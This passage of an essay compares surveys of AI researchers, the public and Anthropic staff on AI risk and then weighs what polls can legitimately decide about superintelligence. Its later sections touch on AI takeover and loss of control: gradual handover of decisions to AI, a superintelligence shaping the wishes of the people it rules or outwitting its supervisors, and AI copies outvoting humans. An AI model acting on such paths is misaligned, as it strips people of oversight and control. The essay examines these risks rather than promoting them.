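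The two surveys found largely similar worries. AI Impacts asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same of AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools. In the UCL survey, the most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%).

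The 3.4% also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. The team used separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these add up to 12%, although the true share is probably lower because one answer could count in up to three categories. With broader categories, the team could have reported that worries about powerful AI were about as common as worries about malicious use.

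Nor is the 5% purely a forecast of extinction. AI Impacts also asked more specific questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which would cover a future where people live on under AI rule. It gave different people different versions:

| What might cause extinction or disempowerment | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
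| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause such a disaster, so the third probability can't be higher than the first. Researchers' answers were higher anyway, presumably because the question described how the disaster would happen. These numbers show that many researchers take the danger seriously, but we shouldn't put much weight on the difference between 5% and 10%.

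### What the two sides say about each other's methods

Critics of AI Impacts object mainly to its survey questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and assumed that machines would eventually be able to outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't say how it would happen. Other critics pointed to funding from organisations linked to effective altruism. O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking AI researchers for probabilities assumes their work gives them a privileged view of the future.

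Katja Grace, who leads the survey, responds to the suspicion that worried researchers were more likely to take part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* she explains that the invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, that respondents were paid, and that 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Her best evidence is that people who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so an influx of worried specialists can't have produced that figure.

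This reply doesn't answer Dietterich's objection, though. People who have hardly thought about a subject are most likely to take a cue from the question and write down a small round number. Grace and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when people first read the odds of some rare events. The median of 5% probably means that respondents couldn't rule the outcome out.

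In return, AI Impacts criticises the UCL survey for its 4% response rate, compared with 15% for its own, and for reporting no attempt to measure whether people who didn't respond held different views. The UCL team gives its response rate as 7.6%. Both figures are consistent with the UCL data. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 started the survey (7.6%), 5,318 finished it (5.3%) and 4,260 were included in the analysis (4.3%), because the team kept only completed surveys with a recorded "yes" to the consent question. AI Impacts counted 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, and about 95% of those respondents finished. If only finished surveys are counted, the response rate is about 14% for AI Impacts and 5% for UCL.

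AI Impacts has the stronger sample, but the UCL team asked the better question for learning what researchers care about. The UCL team acknowledges that people interested in such surveys are unlikely to be typical, and it offered the questionnaire only in English. Neither survey supports the claim that AI researchers as a whole expect doom, or that they dismiss the possibility.

### What Anthropic's staff expect

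Company staff are another distinct population. In August 2026 Anthropic asked its employees and the American public to forecast what AI will be able to do, using mostly the same questions for both groups. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff who responded and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

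Differences in method affect the comparison. Park (2026), in the Korean-language summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, reports that 1,334 staff from every department answered an internal poll, which Anthropic didn't weight, while 10,980 adults came from an opt-in online panel. Between 12% and 21% of the public chose "don't know", depending on the question, and Anthropic excluded those answers. Including them would lower the public's figure from 39% to between 31% and 34%. Staff had no "don't know" option, though they could skip questions. When the polling firm repeated the survey with another 7,613 adults in September, the public's figure was 44%.

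None of this comes close to accounting for the gap of about 50 points. The two groups largely agreed about what AI can already do, so their disagreement is about how fast it will improve. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.

The gap in forecasts isn't limited to Anthropic's staff. Stanford HAI describes a panel of AI experts whose answers the Forecasting Research Institute compares with the public's. In forecasts about AI's capabilities, the public matched the experts only 9% of the time, and where they differed it usually expected slower progress. The median expert thought generative AI would assist 18% of American work hours by 2030, and the median member of the public thought 10%. (A summary at the front of the HAI report gives the experts' figure as 80%, but the main text has 18%.)

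### What researchers want in the long run

None of these surveys offered researchers a choice between human rule, AI rule, a shared society and a world without superintelligence. The table sorts the questions the surveys did include. "None" means the published results described here include nothing of that kind.

| Survey | Forecasts | Judgments of benefit or harm | Policy preferences | Outcome preferences |
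|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2024 | When AI will have experiences | Whether such AI is more dangerous | Bans, regulation, safeguards | Rights and duties of such AI |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Dates, extinction | Which scenarios deserve concern | Pace of progress, safety research | None |
| UCL, 2024 | Whether human-level AI is inevitable | Benefits against risks, greatest worry | Training data, open-source AI | None |
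| Pew, 2024 | Number of jobs | Effects on areas of life | Regulation | None |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Capabilities, own work, unemployment | None | None | None |

In 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity. This question comes closest to measuring a general preference about the future. Researchers were split, with 34.7% choosing slower progress, 26.9% the current speed and 38.4% faster progress. The American public seems much less divided. In a 2026 AP-NORC survey, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. The surveys were three years apart, however, and the AI progress that researchers were judging in 2023 was different. In the 2023 survey, 70% of researchers also thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority.

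A smaller survey of 475 AAAI members, summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, found that 77% would prioritise designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over directly pursuing human-level AI. That preference, too, is about what to work on now rather than long-run arrangements.

These surveys therefore don't show what percentage of AI researchers would accept the replacement of humanity. AI Impacts asked researchers how likely they think extinction is, and someone who gives it a probability of 20% may dread it. Although 59% of researchers disagreed that developers should "never" build AI with experiences, many of them may want such AI as a colleague or a research subject, not as a replacement for humanity. Researchers' low support for giving such AI political rights is weak evidence that they don't want it to replace us, because someone who did would presumably support those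 rights. A few prominent technologists argue for creating AI that would be a worthy successor to humanity, but that doesn't show how many researchers agree with them.

An existing survey series could settle this by adding one question to its next round. The question would have to distinguish people who would welcome a voluntary replacement of humans by AI from those who merely think it tolerable, and the survey would have to ask it of both AI researchers and the public.

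### Why insiders and the public differ

Many researchers attribute the disagreement to other people not understanding AI. In the AI Impacts survey, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due almost entirely or to a large extent to misunderstandings of AI research. But 58% of researchers gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, so at least about one in eight must hold both views.

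Differences in knowledge about AI don't explain much of the gap between researchers and the public on risk. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 poll, Americans who knew more about what AI can do were more worried about superhuman AI, and also somewhat more likely to accept its benefits. If researchers differed from the public only in knowing more, we would expect them to want more caution, but they wanted less on AI with subjective experiences.

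Daily experience is a more promising explanation for the gap in forecasts. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. People in such an office have seen a way of working that most Americans have only read about. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff and 26% of US adults said that it cuts the time a task takes to a quarter or less.

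Experience with AI can mislead too. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, surveyed people about how much AI increased the value of their work. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects they had in mind past findings about the gap between how productive people feel with AI and how productive they are. People working in AI who don't know those findings may be extrapolating from gains that are partly imaginary.

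Self-selection is probably a large part of why researchers judge AI to be more beneficial than the public does. Few people spend years studying a technology they consider useless or harmful, and researchers who come to see it that way may leave. Selection at Anthropic is unusual because its founders built the company around the fear that AI could end humanity, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. People who doubted that AI would soon be powerful had little reason to apply. The 91% figure may therefore reflect who joins Anthropic as well as what they see there.

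Researchers also differ from the public in ways unrelated to AI. Only 18% of the UCL respondents were women. In the AI Policy Institute's American poll, women were 18 points more likely than men to be more concerned than excited about AI. If that difference held everywhere, the share of people more concerned than excited would be about 6 points lower in a population that was 18% women than in one that was 50% women. Gender would then explain only a small part of the gaps between researchers and the public, which are as large as 30 or 50 points.

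Critics of the industry prefer a financial explanation for the disagreement. Anthropic is now a public company worth $1 trillion, according to Nolan, and employees who own its shares would gain from rapid progress. They therefore have a motive to believe in it and to play down anything that might slow it. But 77% of the UCL respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the sample was still far more positive than the British public. Academics may hope for grants or company jobs, but their financial stake is usually smaller.

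Comparing researchers inside and outside companies gives mixed evidence on whether financial interests shape their views. In the UCL survey, company researchers were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, as we'd expect if those interests mattered. But 43% of them wanted companies to train AI only on text and images whose creators had given explicit permission, even though such a rule could cost their employers a great deal. The share among academics was almost the same, at 47%. Company researchers were also slightly more likely than others to name job losses as their main worry.

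The last explanation is that the two groups expect to bear different risks. An AI researcher may gain interesting work and a high salary from the same technology that leaves a translator unemployed. This fits Pew's results, where the gap was widest on jobs and the economy and narrowest on elections. Failed elections would hurt both groups. This explanation can be true without researchers being selfish or ignorant, and a large majority of those in the UCL survey worried that AI would harm some members of the public more than others.

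Unequal risk explains much less about superintelligence. Extinction would kill researchers along with everyone else, so they have no personal reason to accept a higher chance of it, unless they value the rewards before the disaster or the scientific achievement more than other people do. Unequal risk might matter more if humans permanently lost control. Researchers at the company that built the ruling AI could reasonably expect to have more influence over it than a farmer in Nigeria would, so they might judge the same arrangement less harshly.

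## What survey preferences can legitimately decide

Suppose a worldwide poll found that most people wanted humans to keep control of superintelligence forever. Anyone who concluded that governments should therefore make it so would be relying on four premises:

1. The answers express real preferences.
2. The people who answered can speak for everyone the decision would affect.
3. The answers add up to a preference of the whole group.
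4. A group's preference gives somebody the authority to bring that future about.

That conclusion requires all four, but more modest uses of a poll require less. A legislator deciding whether to hold a hearing on superintelligence, for example, doesn't have to know what all of humanity wants.

### Three choices no survey can avoid

Some researchers want AI to act on the combined values of society, so that its designers don't impose their own. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute argues that the designers would still have to make three ethical choices. Like pollsters, they must decide whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them into one (aggregation).

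Another poll can't settle these choices, because the pollster would first have to decide whom to ask. Baum points out that American women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

The statement against superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025 has the same problem. It calls for a prohibition that lasts at least until there is scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The statement doesn't define the public or explain how to measure buy-in. A poll of American adults and a referendum in every country would both fit this wording but could give opposite results.

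Baum also distinguishes two reasons for consulting many people: it's fair to give people a say in decisions that affect them, and a crowd may find better answers than a few designers would. These reasons conflict, because judging whether the crowd's answers are better takes a standard that doesn't come from the crowd. If the public were often mistaken about superintelligence, that would be grounds for asking somebody else if we wanted good answers, but not if we were asking out of fairness.

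### Whether the answers express real preferences

Baum illustrates the measurement problem with a review of 41 studies that measured discount rates, meaning how much less people value a benefit for each year they have to wait for it. The rates ranged from −6% to infinity. At −6% a year, a benefit in 100 years would be worth almost 490 times as much as the same benefit today, and at an infinite rate it would be worth nothing. Some of the range comes from studying different goods, such as money and health, but Baum attributes much of it to differences in method. Choosing a long-run arrangement also requires weighing the present against the future, so two careful pollsters using different methods could disagree about whether the same public cares about later generations.

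People's actions and words can conflict too. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car could copy her driving or ask her how she thinks she should drive, and either method could arguably reveal her true view. Nobody has lived under a permanent arrangement, so survey answers about one can't be compared with behaviour.

*Democracy and Representation* objects more broadly that people lack the information, analytical skill and imagination to form definite preferences about every alternative. That is surely true of Tegmark's twelve futures, but someone can be certain that she doesn't want AI to kill everyone without knowing how she would rank the other eleven. Rewording a policy question also tends to change the size of the majority more than which side has it. So the first premise is safest for strong rejections and broad policy preferences, and weakest for choices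 between unfamiliar arrangements, where the argument depends on it most.

### The case for giving everyone a say

The all-affected principle holds that if a decision affects you, you should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, attribute its appeal to this simplicity. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, adds that people without a say are likely to face forces they can barely control. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* describes a stricter version, which gives people a say only when a decision affects their essential interests in developing themselves and governing their own lives. Decisions about superintelligence would meet even this stricter test, because superintelligence could leave people unable to do either.

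In a chapter of *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (Bowman, 2022), the political theorist Robert Goodin uses the principle to argue for giving foreigners votes. He argues that it made sense for neighbours to vote together when people mostly affected those who lived nearby, but people now regularly affect others far away. He suspects that existing voters resist this change to protect a privilege, much as Britain's middle class did after winning the vote in 1832. On this view, polls of Americans, who are about 4% of the world's people, can't represent everyone superintelligence would affect.

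*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that Goodin's broad reading is the only coherent one but argues that it defeats the principle's purpose of drawing boundaries between electorates. If almost any decision might affect anyone, everyone gets a vote on everything. Giving everyone a vote on a town's parking rules would be absurd, but it would be much less so for a technology that could kill or rule us all.

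The same paper objects that if people get a say because their interests are at stake, it isn't obvious that everyone should get an equal say. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss giving people votes in proportion to their stake in a decision, or giving everyone the same total voting power to spread over many decisions. Equal votes seem fair for decisions about extinction, which would kill everyone, but are harder to defend for decisions about ending paid work, where a young translator has more at stake than a pensioner.

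A second argument for public authority concerns consent to risk. A surgeon needs a patient's consent even for an operation that will probably help, and companies that build superintelligence would be putting billions of people at risk without asking them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected forecasts from 272 experts on 24 risks. The experts gave five of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe even if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. The study says that many risk-governance frameworks would call a 10% chance over five years intolerable, but acknowledges that bias may have raised the forecasts. It also notes that the people most vulnerable to AI's risks are not those responsible for preventing them, though the same is true of aviation and medicines.

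Nobody could drive a car if it required the consent of every pedestrian. Driving without that consent is easier to justify than building superintelligent AI without it, because drivers and pedestrians both benefit from roads, the risk to each person is small, and voters can change the traffic laws. A 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people means 80 million expected deaths, and if it happened, nobody would be left to change the rules. The gains from AI might not be shared either, as the forum post *The Perpetual Technological Cage* warns.

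A better objection is that a ban imposes risks too. A patient with a disease that superintelligence might cure never consented to waiting, so neither building superintelligence nor banning it has everyone's consent. Governments can end a delay, but nobody can undo extinction, which is a good reason to prefer delay to haste. That reason doesn't justify a permanent ban, which would also deny any such cure to every later patient.

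The third argument is that somebody will decide, and at present a few companies do. Their leaders aren't neutral judges of how much risk other people should bear. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety relative to innovation than others did. The finding concerns a policy preference, and most of these people don't run AI companies, but it suggests that leaving the choice to an elite would change the result.

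### Ignorance, changing opinions and expert judgment

The philosopher Jason Brennan argues that voters know so little that we may be justified in restricting who takes part in politics. Rost (2026) points out in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that rule by a superintelligence would be the extreme case of this argument. Voters do know little about superintelligence, but their ignorance doesn't clearly favour the people building it. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 poll, the respondents who knew most about AI's abilities were the most likely to want superhuman AI delayed or never built.

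David Estlund, another philosopher, gives a more basic reply. He argues that knowing better than other people doesn't give someone the right to rule them, and he calls the mistake of thinking it does the "expert/boss fallacy". For example, a doctor may know exactly what I should eat, but she has no right to force me to eat it.

A defender of public judgment could also appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem, which Torbjörn Tännsjö uses in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* (2007) to explain how voting can find correct answers. Suppose 10,001 people choose independently between two options, one of which is right. If each has a 51% chance of choosing it, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but if each has a 49% chance, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. So the theorem supports public judgment only if people do better than a coin toss, and we don't know whether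 they do on questions about superintelligence. The theorem also requires independent judgments, which people don't make if they have all seen the same films.

Experts have a stronger claim to authority on factual questions, such as whether anyone could control a superintelligence. In Joseph Raz's theory, as Rost describes it, an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People can judge this by the authority's track record without understanding its reasoning, but no expert has a track record of handling superintelligence. Even with perfect forecasts, someone would still have to decide whether a cure for cancer is worth a 2% risk of extinction, and AI researchers have no special skill in deciding what other people's lives are worth. It would be reasonable for experts to estimate the risks and for the public to decide which ones are acceptable.

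Public opinion also changes. Lundgren and Tallberg expect preferences about AI regulation to shift as people experience its effects, and compare them with attitudes to nuclear energy, which have been very sensitive to major events. A vote on superintelligence a week after an AI disaster might go very differently from one a year earlier. This is a strong objection to settling anything permanently with a single poll. It is only a weak objection to public authority over decisions that voters can revisit, since democracies already deal with changing opinion by voting again.

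### Future people and the non-identity problem

People in unpolled countries are missing from the surveys only because nobody has paid to include them. Children are harder to include, though most parents at least care about their own. Baum notes that about a quarter of the world's people are under 15. Nobody can survey people who don't exist yet.

Our decision may determine which people exist in the future, so there is a problem with basing it on a guess about what they would want. Tännsjö quotes Derek Parfit's explanation that a major social policy changes whom people marry and when they conceive, so different children are born. Parfit thought we could plausibly assume that, after three centuries, nobody alive would have been born if we had chosen a different policy.

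A ban on superintelligence and a society shared with AI would therefore lead to different people being born. If life in the shared society turns out worse than under the ban, but still well worth living, its inhabitants can't complain that we should have chosen the ban for their sake, because then they wouldn't have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

Tännsjö concludes that our political decisions don't affect distant future people in the ordinary sense, so leaving them out doesn't violate the all-affected principle. He also says that if some affected people can't take part, it might be better to include none, since those who do will favour themselves. This is an argument against polling the living about the far future, but someone alive today will make the decision anyway, and excluding most of the living wouldn't remove the bias.

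Another approach is to give future people representatives. In his chapter of Bowman's collection, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius imagines that every possible future person has a guardian angel who votes for whatever is best for that person. Each vote is weighted by the person's stake. The result depends on whether existing can be better for someone than never existing.

Suppose people who might be created get votes weighted by their stake in being created. One policy would create 10 billion very happy people, each with a stake of 100, while another would create 11 billion different people with lives barely worth living, each with a stake of 1. The happy population wins by 1,000 billion to 11 billion. But if the second population had 1,001 billion people, it would win. Most people find this result hard to accept, and Parfit called it the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius shows that this voting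 rule ranks futures by their total welfare, as total utilitarianism does.

Now suppose that existing can't be better for someone than never existing. Then people who would exist under only one policy have no stake in the choice, and their guardians abstain. The outcome depends on people who will exist either way, mostly those alive now. So representing possible people either lets them outvote us or hardly changes the outcome.

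Tännsjö prefers to treat decisions about the distant future as moral questions with correct answers, rather than as sums of interests. He thinks an action can be wrong even if it wrongs nobody in particular. I find this more plausible than the view that any action is permissible as long as it changes who is born. If he is right, a poll of living people would be evidence about the correct answer, not a vote on behalf of future people.

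### AI systems that may have interests

Guardians for possible AI minds would make the numbers even larger, and once such minds existed they could ask for votes themselves. Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg, also writing in Bowman's collection, argue that an artificial entity could belong to the electorate, but only if it were sentient or conscious and also capable of something like complying with the law or recognising legitimate authority. They doubt that AI will ever meet both conditions.

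If AI were given standing, copying would be a serious problem. One AI that doubled its number of copies every day would outnumber humanity after 33 days, if there were enough computers to run them. Baum sees a dilemma. Giving each copy a vote could let the AIs outvote all humans, but denying votes to the majority because it would win resembles what apartheid South Africa did. He cites Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks we shouldn't build AI that deserves standing. That would avoid the dilemma, though Baum warns that it might mean giving up some of the most capable systems.

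Whoever controls the copying could also rig the vote by making a trillion voters who agree with them. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, describes the opposite method, in which someone kills everybody with rival values so that an AI surveying the survivors finds only support for the killer. Adding voters would bias the result just as effectively and would look much kinder.

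Humans could protect conscious AI from cruelty without giving it a vote, as they do with children. This is only a partial answer, because children get the vote when they grow up, and a conscious AI that never got it would have a fair complaint.

### Adding up the answers

Even among living humans, different counting rules can produce different winners, and Arrow's theorem shows that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options satisfies a small set of reasonable conditions. Neither counting by person nor counting by country is neutral. India and China together have about 35% of the world's people, but would have only two of 193 votes if each member of the United Nations had one.

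Baum also discusses "protected values", which people refuse to trade for anything else. One person may think that no machine should ever rule humans, and another that nobody should ever keep a conscious mind captive. If both views have infinite strength, adding up preferences cannot decide between them. A pollster can cap the strength of each answer, but then she misrepresents what these people believe.

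The third premise is therefore most secure when people largely agree, because then nearly every reasonable rule gives the same result.

### What a majority may not decide

The fourth premise fails in some cases, however large the majority. In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) sees no limit in principle on who may vote, but thinks the logic of democracy limits what they may vote on. For example, a majority that voted to take away the minority's right to vote would be using a democratic procedure to end democracy.

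Minority rights are the clearest limit on what a majority's preferences can decide. If 90% of people chose to die out and leave the world to AI, they could decline to have children, but they couldn't make that choice for the other 10%. The minority's right to refuse doesn't give it control over everyone else's life, though. Arrhenius points out that even sincere disgust at a neighbour's reading shouldn't give anyone power over it. By the same reasoning, disliking a stranger's friendship with an AI doesn't entitle anyone to veto it.

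Majorities may also have adapted their wishes to what seems possible. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) discusses this problem and takes its name from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Someone who expects AI to take over may tell a pollster that AI rule sounds fine, because wanting anything else seems pointless. Such answers could become common, since 61% of American voters forecast that humans would keep little or no control over superintelligent AI.

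We can't dismiss every adapted preference, since accepting real limits is often wise. A pollster could test for adaptation by telling a random half of respondents that experts consider lasting human control achievable. If support for AI rule were much lower in that group, much of the other group's support would probably be resignation. The problem would be worse after an AI took power, because the AI could shape the wishes of the people who reported being content.

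Finally, choosing a policy is different from binding all later generations. Thomas Jefferson suggested in 1789 that every constitution should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. James Madison replied that the living owe the dead something for the improvements they inherit. Madison's point supports keeping institutions that work, but not making them impossible to change.

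*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and counts being unable to change goals as one way of losing it. By that definition, a generation that locked in its favourite future would take control away from its descendants, even if every AI obeyed orders.

The descendants could object that they are living under rulers they can't remove, even though they would owe their existence to the lock-in. The non-identity problem doesn't defeat this objection, because they wouldn't need to claim that the lock-in had made them worse off. Owing their existence to it wouldn't oblige them to accept its rulers, just as parents don't gain the right to rule a child forever by giving her life.

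### Idealized preferences

If people's actual wishes are ill-informed or resigned, perhaps we should follow the wishes they would have under better conditions. The best-known proposal for doing this is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2004. A superintelligence would work out what humans would want if they knew more, thought more clearly and "had grown up farther together", and then act where those wishes agreed. Baum reports that Yudkowsky was motivated partly by fairness, because he thought the people who program an AI had no right to a bigger say than everyone else.

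The proposal has attractions. Most of us have wanted things we would have rejected if we had known more, and a good friend sometimes acts on what we would want rather than what we say. The proposal would also take into account how strongly people feel. Yudkowsky thought that a muddled preference of 60% of humanity might be outweighed by a strong, clear preference of 10%.

But idealizing people's wishes doesn't avoid Baum's three choices. Somebody still has to decide whose wishes to extrapolate, whether people reflect alone or together, and when to stop. Yudkowsky specified humankind, which would leave out animals and AI. More reflection might not produce better values. Baum's example is the philosopher David Benatar, whose careful reasoning led him to conclude that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out.

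An even more serious objection is that no one could check the result. Suppose the AI announced that our wiser selves would want it to rule. If we agreed, we would be taking its word for it, and if we disagreed, it could say that we weren't wise enough yet. Rost points out that legislatures can monitor the central banks they delegate power to, whereas a superintelligence would understand its supervisors far better than they understood it.

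We can trust doctors without following all their reasoning because we can see whether their patients recover. We couldn't check an AI's account of our idealized preferences this way, since there would be no second humanity to compare ours with. A more promising safeguard would be to let actual people reject the AI's proposal. Yudkowsky allowed for real votes, but Baum quotes him as saying that this should wait until "people are grown enough to handle it", which would remove the check when it matters most. Idealized preferences are probably more useful as advice, with the AI giving people arguments that they can assess and reject.

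### Uses of polls, ranked by the authority they need

The table starts with the use that needs the least authority.

| Use of a poll | What would justify it |
|---|---|
| Showing that consent is absent | Many of the people at risk object |
| Setting the agenda | Enough people care for officials to investigate |
| Ruling out futures almost everyone rejects | The rejection survives new wordings, samples and counting rules |
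| Choosing among reversible policies | Elected bodies make the decision, and the losing side can reopen it |
| Fixing a permanent order | Everyone it would bind agrees, including people not yet born |

A poll can show that consent is absent without establishing a group preference. If a company claimed that humanity had agreed to superintelligence, one good poll with many objectors would refute it. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute uses polling this way. Hardin quotes him as saying, "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." He added that the institute had asked, and that people found it unacceptable, though it had asked only 2,000 Americans.

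Tegmark went further in the same press release, saying that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have reached that figure by subtracting the 5% who supported fast, unregulated development from 100%, which counts everyone who was unsure as an opponent. The poll's policy answers show that the public hasn't consented, but not that nearly everyone has refused.

Using surveys to set the agenda needs only slightly more justification. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who debated against Tegmark on banning superintelligence, gave a good defence of it when he told Robert Wiblin that in a democracy the people are supposed to have an impulse and the government is supposed to react to it. Critics can answer that pollsters help create the impulse through the questions they choose, but an unnecessary hearing prompted by a survey does little harm.

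Using survey preferences to rule out futures is more contested. The best argument for it is that when nearly everybody rejects something, disputes about measurement and aggregation hardly matter. Critics can reply that large majorities have been badly wrong, as when most white Americans rejected marriage between black and white people. Near-unanimity deserves much more weight when people reject a future in which AI kills them than when they reject any rights for conscious AI, because in the first case they are defending themselves and in the second they would be deciding someone else's fate.

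Lundgren and Tallberg make a democratic case for using survey preferences to choose among reversible policies, arguing that people are more likely to trust and comply with regulation that matches their preferences. The main objection is Brennan's worry about ignorant voters, which supports letting legislatures weigh polls against expert advice instead of obeying the polls. It is harder to determine which policies are reversible. Governments can lift a pause, although a rival may have moved ahead in the meantime. Letting companies build superintelligence might be impossible to undo.

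Small steps can also add up to an irreversible loss of human control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes people and institutions handing one decision after another to AI, each time for a sensible reason, until humans have formal authority but no real influence. A poll might find majority support for every step. Before taking any of these steps, a government should ask whether people could still take the power back in practice.

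No survey could justify fixing a permanent order, because even a unanimous vote of everyone alive would lack the consent of the people who would spend their whole lives under the result. Refusing to choose also shapes the future, perhaps irreversibly, so the living should at least choose deliberately. That may justify quick action to prevent extinction or a takeover, which would end everyone's ability to choose, but it doesn't justify making the majority's favourite arrangement unchangeable. A ban on superintelligence should meet the same standard, so its supporters should want later generations to be able to renew or repeal it.
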